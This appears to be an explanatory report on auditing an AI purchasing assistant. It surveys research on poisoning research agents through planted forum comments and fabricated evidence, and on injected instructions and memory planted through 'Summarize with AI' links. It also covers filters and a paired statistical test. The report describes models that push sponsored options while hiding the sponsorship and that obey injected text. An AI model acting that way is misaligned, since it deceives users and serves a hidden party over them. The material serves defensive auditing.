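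### Why deep-research agents return to the same pages

A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that searching this broadly is often weak protection against a single planted page. An agent words its searches differently each time, but the search engine keeps returning the same popular threads. For example, a long discussion of how to cancel a subscription is relevant to almost any version of that question.

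One study tested three systems with openly available code, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a service. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of these pages were from Reddit.

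In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 product-comparison questions. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these recurring pages, so a single comment on one of them could affect both systems.

Zhang and colleagues chose the user-written page that each system retrieved most often on a topic and simulated adding a comment of about 13 words that promoted an invented product or business. Their software inserted the comment into the search results before the agent received them, so no false text appeared on the web. The comment had no effect unless the search returned that page. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* describes one case in which a system recommended an invented dating app called SilverPath to divorced men over 50.

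| System | User-written share of retrieved pages | Runs in which the altered page reached the agent | Invented name in report, all runs | Invented name in report, after retrieval | Same, with three altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 61.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% | 52.4% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% | 41.7% |

With one altered page, the invented name appeared in 38% to 51% of reports when the agent retrieved that page, and in 22% to 37% of all reports. The study's abstract presents the higher range as if it covered all reports. With three altered pages, the ranges were 42% to 62% after retrieval and 33% to 46% overall.

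The design of the system affected these rates. Co-STORM copied every retrieved snippet into its notes, while OmniThink passed on only the three pieces of text closest in meaning to each part of the report. The rates also depended on the topic. When STORM retrieved the altered page, it always mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, none of the systems retrieved the altered page. The hospital therefore can't assume that any of these rates apply to infusion pumps.

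A search snippet typically has about 25 words, so thirteen words are a large part of it. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words of planted text at the end. The planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. With three altered pages, the invented name still appeared in 30% to 53% of reports after retrieval, 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with snippets.

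After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of online communities about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already attempting such manipulation. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from similar communities through Co-STORM. The altered content reached the agent in 99 runs, and an invented compound appeared in 46 of the 460 reports (10%).

Zhang and colleagues studied commercial systems by counting their citations rather than attacking them, because they couldn't intercept the systems' searches, and posting false text on the live web would have exposed real users to it. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748). Citations cover only part of what a system retrieves, so the lower figure doesn't establish that OpenAI's system is safe. The attack results come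 from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may treat planted text differently. The tendency to retrieve the same pages probably depends less on the model, because the search engine ranks the results.

### Harmful and helpful evidence together

An evidence set usually contains genuine documents that could correct a planted one. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), using health questions that have an evidence-based answer, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already judged web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added documents that a language model had generated to mislead. In most tests they gave the documents directly to the model, so those results don't show whether a search would have retrieved the planted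 ones.

The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the medical evidence when the question had neutral wording.

| Evidence given to the model | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| One helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| One harmful page by a human author | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
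| One document generated from scratch to mislead | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

The figures without evidence are imprecise because they rest on only 27 general and 22 COVID-19 questions, but the generated documents caused a fall far too large for this imprecision to explain. These documents also did much more harm than ordinary misinformation from the web, so a system that copes with the usual errors in its sources may still fail against a deliberate attack. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that models resist false claims about COVID-19 better because their training emphasised that topic. If so, obscure topics such as faults in a particular infusion pump may be among the least protected.

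The paper concludes that models can stay accurate when helpful evidence is also present. Its results support this when most of the evidence is helpful. GPT-4.1 was right in nearly every case when given eight helpful passages and two misleading ones. On general health questions whose wording leaned towards the correct answer, it was right 92.5% of the time without any documents. With one helpful page and one misleading document generated from scratch, it was right only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on their order, so the helpful page recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the misleading document.

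In another test, ranking software chose ten passages for each question from the whole collection. More than nine in ten of these passages came from documents generated to mislead, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutrally worded general health questions fell to 13%. The test shows what can happen when planted documents dominate the evidence, but it overstates how easily they could come to dominate it, because they made up about 77% of the collection, a far higher share than an outsider could normally plant.

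### Evidence that is hard to falsify

A model can reject a planted claim that contradicts well-known facts. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied fabricated evidence that doesn't contradict such facts, like an alleged leak or a statement from an invented expert. They used GPT-4.1 to write 4,800 false claims with supporting evidence, starting from real news articles. Models then gave each claim a belief score from 1 to 5.

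GPT-5's average belief rating for the subtlest claims was 1.94 without evidence. It rose to 3.91 with evidence that GPT-4.1 had revised over three rounds to remove obvious errors, but was only 1.72 with unrevised first drafts. Across seven models, belief rose by an average of 93%, but percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5's increase of about two points is clearer because it moved the model from disbelief to belief. More reasoning didn't help. Qwen-turbo averaged 4.05 when it reasoned before answering and 3.36 when it didn't.

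Wan and colleagues also gave the models 800 requests for advice, with and without the fabricated evidence. The evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions, often replacing cautious advice with riskier advice. The 29% includes every changed suggestion, whether or not the new advice was harmful.

A higher rating is also not necessarily a reasoning error, since human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated items credible. The belief scores all concern false claims, so they can't show whether a model treats fabricated and genuine evidence differently. An auditor who uses this test should add genuine reports of the same kind and compare how far each type shifts the scores.

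The same addition would improve Wan and colleagues' test of their proposed defence, in which a second model infers the purpose of each piece of evidence and places a warning before it. GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, but only to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B wrote them. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have made the deception easier for it to describe. To support the method, the paper reports that GPT-5 identified about 99% of the fabricated items as supporting the claim. But genuine evidence also supports claims, so this result does not show that GPT-5 can recognise deception.

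### What an auditor inspects

The hospital's auditor can start by measuring how concentrated the sources are. This means collecting perhaps 40 questions that officers might really ask about infusion pumps, running them all and saving every page that the search step returns. Zhang and colleagues use a simple measure for this:

recurrence of a page = questions for which the system retrieves it ÷ all questions on the topic

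A forum thread that appears for 28 of the 40 questions has a recurrence of 0.7. The auditor should count all retrieved pages, because a page can influence an answer without being cited. High recurrence is not a fault in itself, since some pages, such as a regulator's recall page, should appear often. Recurrence also does not measure whether a page is accurate.

The auditor then records who can change each page that recurs often. A public forum is an obvious risk, but a shared folder where suppliers upload their own tender documents is just as open to those suppliers. A list of well-known platforms is not enough. Zhang and colleagues used a list of eight sites, and they acknowledge that it could miss other sites open to the public, as well as private sites that an attacker has broken into.

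The auditor should look closely at recent changes, especially any made after the hospital announced its purchase. Wikipedia keeps a history of each page, forums date their comments, and the auditor can compare other pages with archived copies. Old pages can be unreliable too. Zhang and colleagues recount that one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, which went undiscovered for over a decade. The live page may also differ from the text the model received, because search engines take time to register changes and an agent may have read only a snippet. The auditor should inspect the logged text if the operator kept it.

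Near-duplicates can make one source look like several. Naphade found that models tend to overweight paraphrases, so the auditor should group documents by the claim they make, trace each claim to its origin and count all its copies as one source. Software can detect shared wording, but it may miss a careful paraphrase. Another sign of a common origin is that several documents cite the same unusual figure, unnamed expert or untraceable test. If a page cites an authority, the auditor should look for the statement in that authority's own records.

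Awkward writing is a poor sign that text was planted. Zhang and colleagues measured the fluency of 300 planted and 300 genuine snippets by how predictable each was to a language model, which is a common way to detect machine-made attacks. The planted snippets were slightly more fluent, so a filter that rejected awkward text would have removed genuine posts first.

### Filters before the model answers

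The simplest defence is to block every site with user-written content. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, which then retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. An automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that blocking still harms the reports by removing first-hand experience, a loss the score doesn't detect. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The hospital, for example, could miss a nurse's post that gives the first sign of a fault.

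Other filters examine the retrieved documents and discard only some of them. TRIS, by Bin Munir and colleagues, makes up to three checks:

1. It sorts the documents into groups by meaning and keeps the largest group.
2. It discards documents whose opening words closely repeat the question, which is the trace that simple PoisonedRAG passages leave.
3. If the first two checks disagree, a language model answers the question from memory and discards documents that strongly contradict its answer, unless they give evidence of a genuine update.

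With five planted passages per question and 50 retrieved documents, TRIS cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on one question set, from 87% to 14% on a second and from 64% to 4% on a third. Attackers who paraphrased the question could evade the second check, and they succeeded 32% of the time on the first set. Applying the third check every time cut this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

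TRIS can also discard legitimate evidence. If most of the 50 documents are product descriptions and two are recall notices, the notices may fall outside the largest group. A new recall may also contradict what the model learned in training. The exception for genuine updates should protect it, but might also let through ToxicRAG documents, which imitate such updates. On the second question set, where answers require facts from several documents, accuracy with the filter was 58%, 16 points lower than without an attack. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this gap to the third check discarding useful evidence.

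*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which assumes instead that planted passages resemble one another. For questions that a single passage can answer, RAGDefender splits the retrieved passages into two groups and finds the five most characteristic terms in the whole set. If more than half of the passages contain most of those terms, it takes the size of the larger group as the number of planted passages, and otherwise the size of the smaller group. It then discards that many passages, choosing those that appear most often among the most similar pairs.

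RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate against a Gemini model from 89% to 2% when there were four planted passages for every genuine one. It needs no extra calls to a language model and takes less than a second. But its effectiveness depends on the rest of the system. With six planted passages for every genuine one, it reduced the attack success rate on one question set from 57% to 10% in a system design called SELF-RAG, but only from 87% to 78% in BlendedRAG.

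The published equations also imply three weaknesses. First, the filter always treats one of its two groups as planted, so it discards at least one passage even when all of them are genuine. Second, it can treat real agreement as an attack. For example, if the evidence set contains one brochure from supplier B and four independent reports of the same fault in supplier B's pump, and the reports share the key terms, the filter would probably discard all four reports and keep the brochure. Third, it can miss a single planted document. Even if it correctly estimates that there is only one, it discards one of the two most similar passages, so a planted document unlike the others survives.

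Given the same evidence set, TRIS could therefore discard the documents that RAGDefender keeps, and vice versa. Keeping the largest group works when planted documents are a minority, and discarding the most similar passages works when there are several planted documents. An operator usually doesn't know which situation applies.

An auditor should test any filter on clean evidence as well as poisoned evidence. Some clean cases should contain a single genuine warning among many favourable pages, and others should contain several independent reports that agree. The operator should log every discarded document so the auditor can count how many were legitimate. The hospital could exempt recall notices it obtains directly from the regulator from the filter, since an outsider would have to compromise the regulator's records to plant one.

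## Steering through system prompts, injected instructions and saved memory

An instruction to favour supplier A needn't claim anything about the pumps, so filters for planted documents, which look for false claims, can miss it. The operator can write such an instruction into the system prompt, an outsider can hide it in content the model reads, or the assistant can save it to memory and apply it in later conversations.

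| Route | Who can use it | How long it lasts | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator, which may be a vendor that runs the system for the hospital | Until the operator changes the prompt | The operator's configuration |
| Injected instruction | Anyone who can write to a page, email or file that the model reads | As long as the system keeps retrieving that content | The logged evidence set |
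| Saved memory | Anyone who can get the assistant to save a note | Until someone deletes the note | The assistant's memory settings |

### Why a model can lose track of authority

Instructions from all three routes reach the model in one long text. Markers show where each message begins and whether it came from the operator, the user or a tool such as a search engine. The model has to learn in training how much authority each marker carries. Training usually aims for an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, where the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that if this training worked perfectly, a command in a retrieved document would not override the operator's instructions. The hospital would still have no protection against a biased operator, because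 the hierarchy puts the operator at the top.

Models often break the hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,300 conflicts. Compliance with the hierarchy averaged 84.6% when the user contradicted the system prompt, but only 69.6% when text from a tool contradicted the user's request. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular model. The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in such weaknesses.

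In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) investigated what determines which instruction a model follows when instructions conflict. They changed each instruction's position, role marker or written label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment", but kept its wording the same. They tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first line in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the lines were in separate messages, this fell to between 23% and 63%.

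When instructions conflicted in tasks about choosing a tool or a place to save a file, models followed a policy at the start of the conversation less often if it was a real system message than if it was a labelled user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared with every model and setting. The conflicts were about matters like file locations and naming styles, so the percentages may not hold for purchasing advice. At most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, so the hospital's officer would probably see an ordinary recommendation.

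*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation based on models' internal activity. It used probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. The probes showed that models represent injected text as the role it imitates, regardless of how the text is marked. A passage on supplier A's website could therefore gain some of the officer's authority by sounding like a request from the officer.

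Explaining the hierarchy to the model doesn't reliably solve this. In *IHEval* (2025), adding a paragraph explaining the order of priority brought no noticeable improvement. McCauley and colleagues found that warnings about untrusted tool content helped some models but not others, so an operator can't rely on such a warning without testing it.

### Operators that favour an option

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates were 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers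 chose the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for one airline can't explain the results.

The models recommended the sponsored flight to apparently wealthy users 64% of the time and to disadvantaged users 49% of the time. An auditor who tests only one kind of user could therefore misjudge how strongly a prompt steers other users.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. A fact-checker would have passed these answers, and general quality tests might also miss the problem, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to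 serve advertisements reduced their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

A system prompt shows an auditor what the operator wanted, but it may have a different effect. When Wu and colleagues also told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. An auditor therefore still needs to test the hospital's model, even if its system prompt contains a reassuring line.

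Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, so the effect isn't limited to the models in the original study. In another test, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user said they were in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, according to a keyword count that could include warnings against the lenders. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and estimated that such errors were below 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of nearly 10%.

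### Instructions hidden in retrieved content

Website owners have a financial reason to inject instructions, just as they have long had one to raise their pages in search results. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic test of such injections. The researchers collected manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories and asked models to recommend products in order. They tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each category by adding text to the start of its page. A language model wrote the text, and the researchers' software tested each version, kept the most effective ones and asked the model to improve them.

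The promoted product rose by an average of 5.0 places out of a possible 7 with GPT-4 Turbo, and by 6.0 with Llama 3 70B. Pfrommer and colleagues also put the texts written for GPT-4 Turbo on live web pages and gave the addresses to a model from Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. The products still rose by an average of 2.9 places. In all these tests, the model received the altered pages directly, so the results measure only the pages' influence after retrieval.

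These models are old, but more recent results suggest that biased content remains harder to prevent than unauthorised actions. McCauley and colleagues found that several models resisted injected commands to misuse a tool more reliably than commands to change the language or facts of an answer. This matters for the hospital because a model can bias a recommendation without doing anything forbidden. An assistant that refuses to place an unauthorised order for supplier A's pumps might still leave A's recalls out of a summary.

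An injection can also backfire, as *The Injection Paradox* found with Claude models. The auditor should therefore test for changes in both directions.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons and saved memory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions in assistants' memories, a technique it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Each button links to an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and the web address contains a prompt. When the user clicks, the assistant opens and runs the prompt. The prompt contains the request for a page summary that the user expects, but also an instruction to, for example, remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may use it weeks later when the user asks for advice.

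The instruction hierarchy gives little protection here because the prompt arrives as the user's own message. Even a model that always ranked user messages above web content would have reason to follow it.

The saved note can also hide the instruction's origin. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a Microsoft demonstration that used an invented website, ProductivityHub. The resulting note recorded the site as the user's preferred source for productivity advice, so anyone who read it later would think the user had chosen the site.

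Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to the post's summary (the main text gives 50 examples and "more than a dozen" industries). All the companies were real businesses, and some prompts promoted health or financial services. Free tools for adding the buttons to a website make the technique easy to copy.

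These figures count only attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons, how often assistants saved the notes or whether the notes changed later recommendations. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The researchers looked at links in email, so the figures don't measure how common the buttons are on the web.

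Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The hospital could search its email and web logs to find out which officers received or clicked such links. The search would miss prompts that use other words, so the auditor should also read the saved notes and ask officers which ones they recognise. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is a weaker check because Wu and colleagues found that models often leave out a sponsor's role.

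### The paired prompt test

An auditor can measure the effect of a suspect instruction by asking the system the same question with and without that instruction and comparing the answers. The evidence set, model version and settings must stay the same. Each run should start in a new conversation with memory-saving turned off, so that one run can't affect the next.

The auditor removes the line that favours supplier A from a system prompt, or the saved note from memory. In a page with an injected instruction, the auditor removes only the command, so that the rest of the page stays in the evidence. Laddha and colleagues showed that position can decide which instruction a model follows, so it is better to replace the removed text with a neutral sentence of similar length than to delete it, which would shift everything after it.

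Suppose the hospital's auditor suspects that a line in the system prompt steers the system's recommendations, and tests it on 100 purchasing questions. The system recommends supplier A 62 times with the line and 41 times without it. The table shows how the answers pair up.

| | Without the line: A | Without the line: another supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the line: A | 35 | 27 | 62 |
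| With the line: another supplier | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 33 questions where the answer changed. If the line had no effect, random variation would cause these changes, and each would be as likely to go towards A as away from A. The test measures how far the actual split, 27 to 6, is from an even one:

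χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (27 − 6)² ÷ (27 + 6) = 441 ÷ 33 ≈ 13.4

where b is the number of answers that changed towards A and c is the number that changed away. The auditor compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. If the line had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 3 of every 10,000 such tests.

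The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few answers change, so with fewer than about 25 changes the auditor should calculate the exact probability, treating each change as a coin toss. In this example, the exact p-value is also about 0.0003. If the auditor wrongly treated the two sets of answers as coming from different questions, the p-value would be about 0.003. The paired test is more sensitive because it accounts for the fact that some questions favour A whatever the prompt contains.

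The auditor should report the size of the effect as well as the p-value. Here, the line raised A's share by 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 32 points. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the line had no effect. If 33 answers changed, the changes would have to split at least 23 to 10 to reach the conventional 5% level, so the test could easily miss a real effect of a few points.

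Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should also do two runs of the version without the line. If about 12 answers change between those runs, six toward A and six away from it, random variation could explain the six changes away from A in the main test. If almost none change, the line probably pushed some answers away from A.

The test also assumes that the 100 questions are separate cases. A hundred rewordings of one question show only how the system handles that question, not how it handles purchasing in general. Maier and colleagues used McNemar's test on 1,000 pairs of answers, with and without an added request from the user. The request turned 465 answers away from the sponsored flight and 6 towards it (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹²⁹). But all the pairs came from variations on one flight-booking task, so even such a small p-value can't show that the same request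 would work for infusion pumps.

How the auditor scores the answers can matter as much as the statistics. Maier and colleagues had three language models judge the same replies, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. An early version of their software measured only 4.7%, because the judge ran out of space before it gave a verdict. The hospital's auditor can avoid much of this by making the system put the chosen supplier's name in a fixed field. If a person or model has to judge the answers, the judge shouldn't be told which version produced them.

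A test that keeps the evidence fixed misses any harm an instruction causes by changing what the assistant retrieves. For example, a note that tells the assistant to trust a website may affect which pages it looks for, so the auditor should repeat the test with live searches and record what the system retrieves each time. Two instructions can also mask each other's effects. If the system prompt and a saved note both favour A, removing only one might change nothing, so the auditor should also test with both removed.

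### What an outside auditor can infer

Users who can't see or change the system prompt can still change how they ask their question. Maier and colleagues asked models to list every flight in a neutral table and then choose the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open-weight models and from 53% to zero across the two OpenAI models. The price rule may have caused most of the drop, although the paper's title credits the table. A request with a similar rule but no table cut the rate to 2.4%.

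The hospital's officer could ask for a table of each supplier's five-year cost and unresolved recalls, then tell the system to apply the hospital's purchasing rule. If the recommendation changes from A to B, the original answer didn't follow that rule. This check gives the officer a better basis for the purchase, but the change doesn't prove there was a hidden instruction, since the system may not have had the rule when it first answered.

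An unchanged answer doesn't rule out steering either. When Maier and colleagues asked models to drop the booking-site role and act as independent advisers, the sponsored rate for gemma-4-E4B barely changed, from 45% to 46%. The table request cut the rate to 1%, which showed that the instruction was still steering the model.

A consistent preference for A could also come from the model itself. Pfrommer and colleagues found that, even without an injection, GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on product names and very little on the retrieved pages. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also have built-in preferences among sources. Such preferences remain when the operator removes its prompt.

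If the operator reveals which model it uses, an outsider can narrow down the cause by sending the same questions and evidence to that model without the operator's software. If the preference for A disappears, something the operator added is probably responsible. It could be the system prompt or the ranking of documents, which is hard to rule out because the outsider rarely knows exactly what evidence the operator's system supplied. Asking the deployed model for its system prompt can provide a lead, but the model may refuse or make up a prompt.

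Memory is easier to test from outside. Many assistants let users view saved notes and turn memory off, so an officer can run the full paired test without the operator's help.

### Why the standard includes disclosure

A significant result in the paired test shows that an instruction changes the advice, but not whether the instruction is improper. The hospital might prefer supplier A because its nurses already know how to use A's pumps. A software vendor might write the same instruction because A pays it a commission. The test could produce the same 27-to-6 split either way, so the auditor has to find out why the operator wrote the instruction and whether users know about it.

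US consumer policy treats disclosure similarly. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes a 2015 Federal Trade Commission policy. Under this policy, advertising that people can't recognise as advertising is deceptive if it misleads them into thinking it is independent or impartial. The policy is about consumers and may not apply to a hospital's purchase, but an officer who mistakes a paid preference for neutral advice is misled in the same way.

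Disclosure also gives the auditor a claim to test. If the operator says it favours A only when two offers are about equal, the auditor can run the paired test on cases where B is clearly better under the hospital's rule. Removing the line should then change almost no answers. If many answers move from A to B, the line has more influence than the operator disclosed.

The index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues suggests that a preference can cause bad decisions even when it is disclosed, so the hospital should require both disclosure and accurate recommendations.

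Operators can design systems to make these checks easier. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes a design that fetches ordinary and sponsored material separately and marks the sponsored text before the model writes its answer. If the operator logs both kinds of material, an auditor can remove the marked text and run the question again.

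## How true evidence misleads when it is selected or reframed

Leaving out some true evidence, or changing how the rest is presented, can bias a decision even after sponsored text and hidden instructions are removed. A supplier or vendor may do this deliberately, but a model can also do it when nobody wants it to.

### Five ways to frame the same evidence

Suppose ten other hospitals have each tried both suppliers' pumps and written a report. Six preferred B and four preferred A. The purchasing officer sees only a summary, which could favour A in any of these ways without containing a false statement.

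| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Relevant evidence is missing | The summary covers all four reports for A and only one of the six for B |
| Ordering | The same evidence comes in a different sequence | The four reports for A come first |
| Repetition | One piece of evidence looks like several | A report for A appears again as a press release, a news item and a blog post |
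| Changed emphasis | Some evidence gets more space or prominence | Each report for A gets a paragraph, while the six for B share a sentence |
| Changed description | The wording makes evidence look stronger or weaker | The reports for A are "hospital evaluations" and those for B are "feedback from staff", although hospital staff wrote all ten after similar trials |

Reframing can change the emphasis evidence gets or how it is described. In practice, reframing and selection overlap. For example, a summary that covers six reports in one sentence gives them little emphasis and has probably left out most of what they found.

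### One set of reports, two conclusions

A short calculation shows how much these changes can matter. Assume that the officer starts with no preference, so each supplier has a 50% chance of being the better one. Assume also that the reports are independent and that each favours the better supplier with probability 0.6. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each report multiplies the odds for the supplier it favours by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If b reports favour B and a reports favour A, then

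odds that B is better = 1.5^(b − a)

With all ten reports, the odds for B are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 69%.

Now suppose the summary shows only the four reports for A and one for B. An officer who trusts it calculates odds of 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1 for A, or 77%.

Reframing can mislead almost as much as selection without hiding anything. Suppose the summary covers all ten reports but describes the six for B so that each seems only 52% reliable. Each of those six then multiplies the odds for B by 0.52 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 1.08 instead of 1.5, and together they multiply them by about 1.62. The four reports for A still multiply the odds for A by 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06, so the odds for A are 5.06 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 3.13 to 1, a probability of about 76%.

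| What the officer sees | Probability that A is better, as the officer calculates it |
|---|---|
| All ten reports, fairly described | 31% |
| All ten reports, with those for A first | 31% |
| All ten reports, plus three copies of one report for A that look independent | 60% |
| All ten reports, with those for B seeming 52% reliable | 76% |
| Four reports for A and one for B | 77% |

Nobody has falsified a report in any of these cases. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the reports doesn't affect the conclusion, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. A person or model whose conclusion changes with the order isn't following the rule.

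The evidence is so evenly divided that a much smaller change in description would also reverse the decision, and a few dismissive words could be enough. The officer starts to prefer A once the reports for B seem less than about 57% reliable, three percentage points below their true reliability. The officer also prefers A if the reports for A seem more than about 65% reliable.

### What missing reports can reveal

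An officer who knows that ten reports exist can work out what the missing five contain. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the reasoning in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a seller can either prove its product's quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, or stay silent, but can't lie. A seller with a 10 will disclose it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 gains by disclosing too. The same argument applies to an 8, a 7 and so on, until buyers assume that any silent seller has a 1.

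In the hospital's case, a system built to sell A's pumps would show every report that favours A. If it shows only five of the ten reports, the other five must all favour B. With the one visible report for B, that makes six for B and four for A, so the officer's estimate returns to 69% for B.

This reasoning works only if the officer knows which supplier the system favours and that it had all ten reports. If the system had dropped five reports at random to save space, the officer could infer nothing about either supplier from their absence, and 77% for A would be the right conclusion.

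The officer must also know how many reports exist, which is less likely. Suppose the officer knows that the system shows every report for A and just one for B, but can't tell whether there were five reports or ten. If there were five, the officer has seen them all. If there were ten, the system has withheld five for B. If the officer initially considers both totals equally likely, Bayes' rule gives A a 53% chance of being better. If the officer initially sees only a 10% chance that there were ten, A's chance rises to 72%. The officer would choose B only if that initial estimate were at least 57%. An officer who is suspicious and knows exactly how the system selects evidence can therefore still make the wrong choice.

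One remedy is to display how many relevant reports the system found and how many it used. These counts are only as reliable as whoever produces them, and an operator could inflate the number of reports shown by including copies. They also don't protect against reframing, because the officer sees all ten reports and has no missing ones to ask about.

### A known selection rule can still mislead

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed that a persuader can gain by choosing what evidence to produce, even if the audience knows the selection rule and reasons perfectly. Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same numbers can be used in an example about pumps.

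Suppose A is the better choice in 30 of every 100 purchases, and the officer buys from A whenever its chance of being better is at least 50%. The vendor of the hospital's system earns a commission on A's sales. It sets up the system to follow a fixed rule:

- When A is better, the summary presents the case for A.
- When B is better, the summary presents the case for A in three out of seven purchases and the case for B in the other four.

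Both cases can consist entirely of true statements, since each supplier usually has some good reports. The officer knows the rule but not which supplier is better.

In 100 purchases, the officer reads the case for A 60 times, 30 times when A is better and 30 times when B is. Each of those 60 times, A has exactly a 50% chance of being better, so the officer buys from A. The other 40 times, the officer reads the case for B and correctly buys from B. The vendor has doubled A's sales from 30 to 60, even though the officer knows how the system works.

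The officer makes the right choice in 70 of the 100 purchases. Always buying from B, without any summary, would have been right just as often, so an audit that compared this system with no advice would find no loss of accuracy. Yet the officer would have been right every time with a system that always presented the case for the better supplier. This is a strong reason to include a neutral system in the comparison.

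The result depends on the vendor committing to the rule in advance and following it. A salesperson would find this hard to promise credibly, but software can apply the same ranking and instructions to every question, at least until the vendor changes them. The result also assumes that the officer has no other evidence. Giving the officer easy access to the ten reports would protect them better than explaining the rule accurately.

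### How models weigh copies and independent sources

These calculations assume a reader who weighs evidence correctly. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* tested whether language models do so, using a dataset called GroupQA. It contains 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents, about nine per question. Naphade searched Google for both the positive and the negative answer to each question, then kept the most relevant paragraph from each page. Two models had to agree on which side each document supported.

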